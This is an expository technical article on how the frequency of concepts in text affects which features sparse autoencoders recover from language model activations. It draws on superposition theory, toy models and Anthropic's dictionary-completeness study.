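# Concept frequency and which concepts sparse autoencoders recover

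## Sparse autoencoders and three kinds of frequency

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can name. The trained SAE has a long list of units, called its dictionary, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code. It is much less clear which things get a unit. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The model could list every London borough when asked, yet the largest dictionary had units for only about 60% of them. Frequency may explain the gap, since people write about some boroughs far more than others, and a dictionary of a given size may have units only for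 those mentioned most often. Researchers dispute how much frequency explains, partly because "frequency" can mean three different quantities.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream. The residual-stream vector at a given layer is the token's starting embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks (the two kinds of block in each layer) have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. By the middle of the network, it carries information about the surrounding text as well as the token itself.

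The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of these vectors. If so, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present. Projecting the vector onto a direction then measures how strongly that concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. A *feature* is a property that the model itself represents, usually as such a direction. Many papers, including that of Templeton and colleagues, also use "feature" for the units of the SAE. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling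 and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call those units *latents*, which distinguishes them from the model's features. The question here is when a feature of the model gets a latent in the dictionary.

Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model stores many more features than its vectors have dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. If few features are present on any one token, the small overlaps between them cause limited interference. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds an artificial test bed this way, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Superposition would explain why single neurons in language models often respond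 to several unrelated things, but it remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise even where neurons outnumber features, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE has two layers. For an activation vector $x$, and a dictionary of $M$ latents, the encoder and decoder are

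$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix with one row per latent, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU). Latent $i$ is active, or fires, when its value $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's decoder column by that latent's value and adds the results to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$. Each latent therefore has a detecting direction in the encoder, which governs when it fires, and a writing direction in the decoder, which it contributes to the copy. Training may start with the two directions equal, as in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), but they can then diverge.

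Training adjusts all of these numbers to make one quantity small, averaged over a large sample of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2\Big].$$

The squared distance between $x$ and its copy is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, to which each latent adds an amount proportional to its activation and to the length $\|d_i\|_2$ of its decoder column $d_i$. Templeton and colleagues use this form. Without the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, training could reduce the penalty without changing the copy by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to match. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE without the penalty could copy its input well and still leave the features tangled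 together.

Frequency affects SAE training because the formula is an average over tokens, with no term for concepts. A small gain on something that occurs constantly can therefore outweigh a large gain on something that occurs once in ten million tokens.

The penalty above, known as L1, depends on both the presence and size of an activation, and so has the defect of biasing every activation towards zero. Three later designs enforce sparsity in other ways.

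- TopK, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scaled to 16 million latents on GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pools a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across all of them. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold takes the place of the batch comparison.
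- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, values above it pass through untouched, and the penalty is simply $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. A count has no usable slope for training to follow, so the method estimates the slope of the average loss from activations that land close to the threshold.

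The autoencoder's design affects what "firing" means. Under TopK, a latent can fail to fire on a token that contains its concept only because $k$ other latents were stronger there. He et al. convert their TopK dictionaries to use thresholds after training, so that whether a latent fires doesn't depend on the other latents.

### Corpus frequency, SAE-data frequency and firing frequency

*Corpus frequency* is how often a concept occurs, per token, in the language model's training text. *SAE-data frequency* is how often it occurs, per token, in the text that researchers ran through the trained model to train the SAE. *Firing frequency*, also called density, is the share of tokens in a sample of text on which a latent is active, so it describes a latent rather than a concept.

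Suppose, with invented numbers, that the element lead comes up five times per million tokens in the model's training text, which includes chemistry papers and safety manuals, but only once per million tokens in the SAE's training text, which is mostly news and blog posts. The SAE has a latent for lead that fires three times per million tokens of the SAE's training text, because it responds to the symbol Pb and to mentions of old water pipes as well as to the name. Each of these figures is a valid measure of lead's frequency. The model may represent lead well because the metal came up often in its training text, while the SAE was trained on text that mentions it at a fifth of that rate.

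Counting also introduces errors. Templeton and colleagues, studying which chemical elements have latents, estimated each element's frequency by searching for its name with a space on either side. They note that this produces false positives for "lead", which is also a common verb. The same search would miss names followed by a comma or full stop.

The gap between corpus frequency and SAE-data frequency varies from project to project. Anthropic trained its SAEs on text that closely resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's pre-training mix, and Templeton and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the two frequencies drives their results. For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues trained their SAEs on SlimPajama, a public text collection, rather than on Meta's mix. Bussmann and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, for both GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, so it matches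 the first model's training text much better than the second's. A finding about frequency from one of these set-ups may therefore not hold in another.

### Firing frequencies sum to L0

Firing frequencies obey a simple accounting rule. Write $p_i$ for the firing frequency of latent $i$, and L0 for the average number of latents active on a token. On any one token, the number of active latents is a sum of $M$ terms, each equal to 1 if that latent is active and 0 if it is not. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the latents fire independently, and the average of the $i$-th term is just $p_i$. Hence

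$$\mathrm{L0} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i, \qquad \text{mean firing frequency} = \frac{\mathrm{L0}}{M}.$$

With an L0 of 100 and 16,384 latents, the average latent fires on 100/16,384 of tokens, which is 0.6%, or about one token in 164. The Gemma dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues also had 16,384 latents, with $k$ set to 16, 32 or 64, so their average latents fired on about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of tokens. Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary had an L0 under 300, and only about 12 million of its latents were alive, meaning that they fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The average live latent fired on fewer than one token in 40,000.

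The mean firing frequency can be far from that of a typical latent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents "dense" if they fire on more than 10% of tokens, and a handful of these account for a good part of L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that such latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000. At 0.06%, there would be 79 of them, contributing at least about 8 to L0. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three kinds of SAE, all with an L0 of 32, and gives median firing frequencies of 0.24%, 0.43% and 1.10%. The kind with the lowest median also had the most latents above 10%, as one would expect if a few frequently firing latents leave less of the total for the rest.

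If a larger dictionary has the same L0 as a smaller one, its mean firing frequency must be lower. The new latents may represent rarer concepts, or they may split up concepts that were already covered, and the rule can't distinguish between the two. For example, splitting one latent that fires on 1% of tokens into ten that each fire on 0.1% lowers the mean without covering any new concept. The rule does show that rare concepts aren't missing because L0 has no room for them, since a million latents that each fire once per million tokens add only 1 to L0. The tighter limit on rare concepts is the number of latents in the dictionary.

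### Zipf's law

How quickly a dictionary runs out of places depends on how steeply concept frequencies fall. Zipf's law is the observation that in many collections, such as the words in a text, the $n$-th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. The millionth item is then a tenth as frequent as the hundred-thousandth, a comparison Templeton and colleagues make when they speculate that the law lies behind their results. If a million concepts followed the law exactly, the top thousand would account for 52% of all occurrences and the other 999,000 for 48%.

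The exact law cannot hold for the latents of a typical SAE. If 16,384 firing frequencies followed $1/n$ and summed to 100, the most frequent latent would fire on about 970% of tokens. The curve must be flatter, at least among the most frequent latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test bed uses a flatter version by default, with an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1 and base frequencies between 40% and 0.05%.

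### What counts as a dedicated latent

*Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines a *concept* as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have. Researchers have to match a latent to a concept before they can say that a dictionary "has a latent for" it. A dedicated latent is one whose main meaning is a particular concept, and researchers test for it in three ways.

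Researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder recovered the true features by comparing directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the cosine similarity between every decoder column and every true feature direction, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. This is the cleanest test, but it works only on artificial data because nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model.

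Researchers can compare a latent's activations with text labeled for where the concept occurs. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Gao and colleagues did something similar with 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent in turn and recorded the best result. Picking the best of many latents can inflate the score, because more latents mean more chances of a lucky match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, found that the matching score of an untrained SAE rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. Any claim that larger dictionaries cover more concepts therefore needs to be compared with an untrained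 baseline.

Researchers can also check whether a latent's description matches the concept. For the boroughs and the elements, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase naming the concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had the model explain what each one fires on. A human rater then judged whether the explanation singled out the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part. A latent explained as "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a latent for Feynman, though it just barely would if the explanation had "especially" in place of "such as". This test scales to real models, but it tests precision more than recall, and the same group reports difficulty in measuring how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. Because subsets count, a latent for one narrow aspect of a concept is also enough to mark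 the whole concept as covered.

The tests can disagree about the same latent. Its writing direction may closely match a feature even though the latent doesn't fire on many of the feature's occurrences. This happens in absorption, where a more specific latent takes over part of a general one's role. Information can also remain in the SAE's copy without a dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state could together identify. A borough without its own latent may likewise be represented by a combination of other latents.

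### Three views

Researchers have offered three accounts of how frequency and coverage are related. One is that larger dictionaries add concepts in order of frequency, so the missing boroughs are the ones people write about least, and a large enough dictionary would include them. A rival account is that larger dictionaries use many of their extra latents for feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one, so a rare borough can stay missing while London gets a dozen latents. A third is that dictionaries reflect the most common tokens in their training text, so much of what looks like coverage of concepts is a record of which words were present.

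## What superposition theory predicts for rare concepts

All three views assume that the language model represents the missing concept. That assumption needs support, because a model with 4,096 dimensions might lack the capacity to represent a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens. The theory of superposition addresses this question, and most of it is based on a network small enough to analyse by hand.

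### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to squeeze many features into few dimensions and then recover them. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. With probability $p_i$, feature $i$ is active and $x_i$ takes a random value between 0 and 1. Otherwise $x_i$ is zero. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

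where $h$ has only $m$ entries and $m$ is smaller than $n$. The column $W_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The layout is the reverse of an SAE's: the middle layer is narrower than the input, and $h$ plays the part of a language model's activation vector.

Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance $I_i$:

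$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\Big].$$

In a language model, a feature's importance would be roughly how much worse the predictions get without it on a token where it matters. Frequency affects the model's loss, as it does the SAE's, because the loss is averaged over inputs.

Without the ReLU, the best network stores the $m$ most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When all five are always active, the network gives the two most important a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, the network stores four of them as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores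 all five as a pentagon.

The share of a dimension that a feature gets is its dimensionality,

$$u_i = \frac{W_i}{\|W_i\|}, \qquad D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (W_j \cdot u_i)^2}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of $W_i$. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds up how much every feature, including this one, lies along the line through $u_i$. A feature perpendicular to all the others has $D_i = 1$, a member of an antipodal pair has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$, a feature at a corner of the pentagon has $2/5$, and one the network drops has 0. If the network packs its features efficiently, the values add up to $m$.

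### The cost of dropping a feature and the cost of sharing

A network with one dimension and two equally important features shows why sparse features share dimensions. It can represent only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

If the network drops a feature, the best it can do is always output that feature's average value, so the error is the feature's variance. If the feature is active with probability $p$ and its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is $p/3 - p^2/4$, or about $p/3$ when $p$ is small.

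If the two features share the dimension, then $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU sets the other output to zero. When both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the expected squared error over both outputs is $p_1p_2/3$.

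Suppose one of two features is active on 10% of inputs and the other on 0.1%. The last column gives the same three options when both features are always active.

| Arrangement | Loss | 10% and 0.1% | Both always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the common feature only | $p_2/3 - p_2^2/4$ | 0.000333 | 0.083 |
| Keep the rare feature only | $p_1/3 - p_1^2/4$ | 0.0308 | 0.083 |
| Store both in opposite directions | $p_1p_2/3$ | 0.000033 | 0.333 |

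Two features that are always active interfere on every input, so the network does better to give one of them the whole dimension. For the sparse pair, dropping the rare feature adds ten times as much error as sharing the dimension. The factor of ten comes entirely from the common feature being active on 10% of inputs. The rare feature's frequency scales both errors and cancels out, so a feature active on one input in a million would give the same ratio. Rarity reduces the benefit of storing a feature and the interference from storing it in the same proportion. This fits an observation by Elhage and colleagues that language models contain information about people of modest fame, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens.

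The argument assumes that the two features are equally important and occur independently. In general, the loss from sharing is $p_1p_2(I_1+I_2)/6$, and with these frequencies the rare feature is worth storing only if its importance is at least about 5% of the common one's. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, write the loss from sharing in terms of the probability that both features are active, which equals $p_1p_2$ only if they occur independently. If the rare feature occurs only with the common one, that probability is $p_2$, the loss from sharing rises to $p_2/3$, and sharing no longer has an advantage. Elhage and colleagues found that training places correlated features in perpendicular directions where it can, and sometimes merges them into one direction where it can't.

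### Competition for room

At most $2m$ directions fit in $m$ dimensions without any two pointing partly the same way, which for Llama 3.1 8B is 8,192. With more directions than that, some pairs must overlap positively, and the ReLU no longer fully protects against interference. When only one feature in such a pair is active, it adds a positive signal to the other feature's output, which registers as a weak false detection. A negative offset $b$ can cancel this signal, but it also weakens the output when the other feature is active.

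Elhage and colleagues tested how a feature's frequency affects the way a model represents it. They began with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs. Training arranged these as a regular pentagon. They then changed how often only one of the features was active. The other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and toward it as it became less frequent. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed. The other four features formed two antipodal pairs, and the fifth feature's vector shrank to zero. The change is abrupt because the losses of the two arrangements cross at that frequency.

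In the pentagon, the cancellation from the two-feature case does not occur. False detections of the rare feature happen as often as its neighbours are active, but the network gains from storing the feature only when the feature itself is active. If it is rare enough compared with its neighbours, the false detections outweigh the gain. Whether the network stores a feature therefore depends on how rare it is relative to the features it shares space with, while making every feature rarer at once helps the network fit more of them.

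Guo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 10,000 features of equal importance and unequal frequencies. As they widened the network, it represented features roughly from most to least frequent. At a critical width it represented all of them, though the more frequent ones still took up more room and had less interference. The critical width grows as $\bar{E}\log(n/\bar{E})$, where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of features active at once. For a hypothetical million features with 100 active at a time, this gives about 920 dimensions, well below 4,096.

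That figure is only a rough guide, because the formula omits a constant factor and applies to features of equal frequency. Unequal frequencies raise the critical width, and Guo and colleagues studied only moderate inequality. Several of their results use frequencies proportional to $i^{-0.2}$, so the most common of 10,000 features is only about six times as frequent as the rarest. Under Zipf's law, it would be 10,000 times as frequent. Features can also be left out for reasons other than rarity. When Guo and colleagues gave every feature the same frequency, networks below the critical width still stored some features and dropped others.

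Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe the same competition as the division of a budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

which is algebraically the same as $D_i$. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and together they cannot exceed the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. Otherwise the network could improve by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity is worth more than this common rate right up to $C_i = 1$, and nothing if even the first sliver is worth less.

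Features get fractions of a dimension when each increase in a feature's capacity brings less benefit than the one before, because loss is then lowest when capacity is spread over many features. If each increase brings more benefit than the one before, loss is lowest when some features get a full dimension and the rest get nothing. Scherlis and colleagues show that sparse features have diminishing returns and dense ones increasing returns, which explains why sparse features form antipodal pairs while dense ones get dedicated dimensions.

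They worked this out exactly for a model that predicts a weighted sum of squared features, in which feature $i$ has weight $v_i$. A feature gets a full dimension if $v_i$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, which depends on the total capacity available. It gets nothing if $v_i$ is below $2\lambda/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the kurtosis, which rises as features are active less often. If each feature is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, with evenly spread values, then $k = 9/(5p)$. At 10% of inputs, $k = 18$ and the network drops features whose weight is less than about a ninth of $\lambda$. At 0.1%, $k = 1{,}800$ and the cut-off falls to about a 900th of $\lambda$.

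Sparse data therefore let the model represent many more features, but this doesn't favour a feature that is rarer than the rest. The model gives every feature the same variance, so a feature's relative rarity has to be expressed as a lower $v_i$, which puts it nearer the cut-off.

### Weak and strong superposition

How quickly a real language model improves with size should depend on whether it drops its rare features or crowds them together. Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) took the toy model, made all features equally important, and set the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's weights. Positive weight decay pushed the network to drop features, while negative weight decay drew every feature's vector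 towards length 1, so the network kept nearly all of them.

Under *weak superposition*, the network represents the most frequent features well and ignores the others. If it represents the first $r$, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of those it ignores:

$$L \propto \sum_{i=r+1}^{n} p_i.$$

In the simplest case, $r$ equals the width $m$. If $\alpha$ is above 1 and there are far more features than dimensions, the sum then shrinks as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. When Liu and colleagues used frequencies that didn't follow a power law, the loss didn't either. Theories in which a model learns discrete units of knowledge, called quanta, from most to least used predict the same behaviour.

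Under *strong superposition*, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. When many more than $m$ directions share $m$ dimensions and spread out as evenly as possible, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about $1/m$, however often each feature occurs. Doubling the width $m$ therefore roughly halves the loss. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the exponent stayed near 1 for a wide range of frequency distributions and rose to about $2(\alpha-1)$ once $\alpha$ exceeded 1.5. They gave reasons for the two extremes of this rule but did not derive it in full.

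Frequency has little effect on the total loss in this regime, but it does affect how individual features are represented. The roughly $m^2/2$ most frequent features, which would be 8.4 million in a 4,096-dimensional model, had the longest vectors and overlapped almost as little as possible. Less frequent features overlapped more. Weak superposition thus predicts that a sufficiently rare concept is absent from the model, while strong superposition predicts that it is present but harder to separate from others.

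Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in the strong regime. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They took each token's direction from the matrix that turns a model's final activation vector into a score for every token. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$, and the loss fell as $m^{-0.91}$, close to the predicted $m^{-1}$.

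This is good evidence that models fit many more tokens than dimensions into that matrix, but weaker evidence about rare concepts. Every token in the vocabulary has a row in the matrix by design, whereas nothing guarantees that a model represents a little-known chemical compound. The match in exponents is also indirect evidence, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss comes from the layers that process the text and not from the storage of features.

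The theory describes networks that have reached their lowest loss, but training may end before a network has fully learned a rare feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE methods, includes a test with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 99% of inputs, about 82% of the features still appeared to be in superposition, because they had occurred in too few training batches for the network to finish learning them. A language model could likewise have room for a rare concept and still represent it poorly because the training data contained too few examples. The audit also separates two kinds of feature with a dimensionality below 0.1. Some have a direction of almost no length, which means the network has dropped them. Others have a direction of appreciable length that overlaps with many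 others, so the network still represents them, though diffusely.

### Missing from the model or missing from the dictionary

Whether a feature has its own dimension in the model doesn't determine whether it has its own latent in an SAE. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) distinguishes the number of true features, the smaller number of dimensions into which the model compresses them, and the number of latents in the dictionary. SAEs are meant to find features that share dimensions, so a feature with only a hundredth of a dimension can still have its own latent. An SAE can also miss a feature that has a whole dimension. A concept may therefore be missing from a dictionary either because the model doesn't represent it or because the SAE failed to recover it.

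Rarity matters more in the SAE than in the model. In the two-feature example, storing a rare feature caused the model little interference because the feature was seldom active at the same time as the other one. In the SAE, a dedicated latent takes up one of the dictionary's $M$ places whether it fires on one token in a hundred or one in ten million. A latent for a rarer concept brings less benefit but takes up the same space, so a dictionary that is too small should leave out rare concepts even if the model represents them well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a version of this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Under certain assumptions, an undersized dictionary recovers the features most prevalent in its training data, even though the model represents all the features.

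Artificial data doesn't come from a language model that could have dropped a feature, so any missing feature is due to the SAE. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test bed, the dictionaries have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so at least three-quarters of the features have no latent of their own.

More latents don't necessarily solve the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. Three designs, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, reproduced 67–73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, although TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that when a few features fire often and most fire rarely, SAEs that explained 71% of the variance found only 7–9% of the true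 directions, almost all for the most frequent features.

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, so it represented even the boroughs for which Anthropic's largest dictionary had no latent. It might still have represented some of them only weakly at the one layer where Anthropic trained the SAE. Training a simple classifier on that layer's activations would test this directly. If the classifier can pick out mentions of a missing borough, the information was available to the SAE and the dictionary failed to capture it.

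## The view that larger dictionaries add concepts in order of frequency

If an SAE with too few latents leaves out the rarest concepts, a larger one should recover them, beginning with the most frequent of those still missing. Some of Anthropic's latents for Claude 3 Sonnet are consistent with this. When Templeton and colleagues mapped the latents with directions close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, they found a group about earthquakes in the dictionaries of 4 million and 34 million latents. The dictionary of 1 million had no such group there, and none of its nearest latents seemed related. One example isn't enough to show that frequency determines what a larger dictionary adds, so they also ran a systematic test.

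### The completeness study

Templeton and colleagues looked for latents by taking the five most active on a concept's name and having a person judge machine-written explanations of them.

Roughly 19 of the 32 London boroughs passed this test in the largest dictionary. Since the model could even name tens of streets in many boroughs, Templeton and colleagues concluded that it has many more features than they had found, and that even larger SAEs might extract the rest. They did not report how often text mentions each borough, so this result shows that the dictionary is incomplete, but not that the missing boroughs are the least mentioned.

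For the chemical elements, they counted mentions by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for each name. Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or not at all did not. They then repeated the analysis for four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They chose concepts expressed by a single word with few other common meanings, and made sure that the frequencies varied widely.

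### A threshold near one over the number of alive latents

In all three dictionaries, more frequent concepts were more likely to have a dedicated latent. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having one was similar for all four categories and lower in the larger dictionaries. In each dictionary, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

Templeton and colleagues then multiplied the concept frequencies by each dictionary's number of alive latents, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If $p$ is a concept's frequency per token and $N$ is the number of alive latents, the result is roughly

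$$\Pr(\text{dedicated latent}) \approx g(pN),$$

where $g$ is an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale that reaches one half when $pN$ is a little below 1. A concept that is ten times rarer therefore has the same chance of a latent in a dictionary with ten times as many alive latents.

For example, take a concept that occurs once in 6 million tokens. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which gives these figures:

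| Dictionary | Alive latents | Threshold is slightly below | $pN$ for this concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | 0.17 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 0.45 |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | 2.0 |

The concept's frequency is about one-sixth of $1/N$ for the smallest dictionary, less than half of $1/N$ for the middle one, and twice $1/N$ for the largest, so it would probably have a latent only in the largest. The curve rises gradually, so a concept this close to the threshold could still have a latent in the middle dictionary or lack one in the largest. If frequency alone determined which concepts had latents, and the counts were accurate, the curve would be a sharp step.

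The rule depends on the number of alive latents, not the total number. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones, and its threshold was lower by a factor of about 11.

The number of alive latents in the largest dictionary is uncertain, because Templeton and colleagues checked for firing on only 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of that size. Some of the "dead" latents may therefore represent concepts close to the threshold. If so, the true value of $N$ is higher than 12 million, and the threshold is less likely to lie below $1/N$.

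Zipf's law would explain why the threshold falls in proportion to $1/N$. If the concept of rank $n$ has frequency $p_n = c/n$, and the SAE assigns its $N$ latents strictly in order of frequency, then the rarest concept with a latent is the $N$-th, which has frequency $c/N$. If frequencies instead followed $c/n^{1.2}$, the threshold would fall faster than $1/N$, but the difference would be hard to detect with the three dictionaries, because the two predictions diverge by a factor of only about 1.6 over an 11-fold range of alive latents. The explanation also assumes that an SAE always gains more from representing the next most frequent concept than from describing a common one in finer detail. Whether this is true depends on how steeply frequencies fall.

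Extrapolating from this rule, Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of text, so it grows as the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would then take about 83 times as much text and 7,000 times as much compute, provided that the share of dead latents stayed the same.

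### Limits of the completeness study

Choosing words with few other meanings avoids most of the false hits that the string search produced for "lead", but the search still misses plurals, translations, and names next to punctuation. Many latents in these dictionaries respond to the same concept in several languages, so a latent for lemons might fire on many mentions that the search missed.

If the search found only a third of all mentions, the true threshold would be three times as high as reported. But if it missed a similar share of mentions for every concept, all three curves would shift by the same amount and stay aligned. The finding that the threshold falls in proportion to $1/N$ is therefore more secure than the finding that it is close to $1/N$.

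The result covers only single-word concepts. For cities, animals, foods and elements, the word alone is enough to indicate that the concept is present, so a string search can count how often it occurs. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries also contain latents for sarcasm and for errors in code, but a string search cannot count how often sarcasm or code errors occur. A latent that mainly responds to the word "turnip" could also pass the test as easily as one that responds to turnips under any description.

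The rater also accepted latents for only part of a concept, so a dictionary could gain coverage by subdividing what it already had. If a small dictionary has one latent for citrus fruit and a larger one has separate latents for lemons, limes and grapefruit, the larger one covers three more concepts by this test, although the smaller one already responded to all three fruits. The study shows that narrower concepts get their own latents roughly in order of frequency, but a smaller dictionary may already have responded to those concepts through broader latents.

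Conversely, an SAE may reconstruct a concept well from several latents without a dedicated one, as in the New York City example. Adding a dedicated latent for that concept would then reduce the error less than adding one for a concept that no combination captures. A concept that is already reconstructed well might therefore need to be more frequent than the threshold to get its own latent, which could explain some of the gradual rise in the curve.

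The study also cannot separate corpus frequency from SAE-data frequency, because Anthropic's two bodies of text were so similar. Training SAEs for the same model on different text would help separate the two frequencies.

### Chance matches in larger dictionaries

Chance matches can also make a larger dictionary appear more complete. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* measures this effect in two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers used photographs that people had labelled for 312 bird attributes or 80 kinds of everyday object. They matched each label with the latent, or group of up to three latents, that best agreed with it, and scored the match by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high.

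The researchers subtracted an untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's score at each dictionary size, because the untrained SAE's score rose with size for both models and both sets of photographs. On everyday scenes, the adjusted score still rose with dictionary size before levelling off. On birds, it peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK and at 2,048 for TopK. Overfitting may explain some of the decline for BatchTopK, whose reconstruction error on test photographs of birds rose as the dictionary grew.

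The researchers then edited photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. With TopK autoencoders on bird images, the latents in larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. Better matching scores can therefore come from latents that only correlate with a concept.

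In the same work, the rare concept of purple underparts had no latent in a TopK dictionary of 256 latents. The best match was most active on four photographs, none of which showed a bird with purple underparts. The researchers attribute this failure to the very small number of such birds in the collection.

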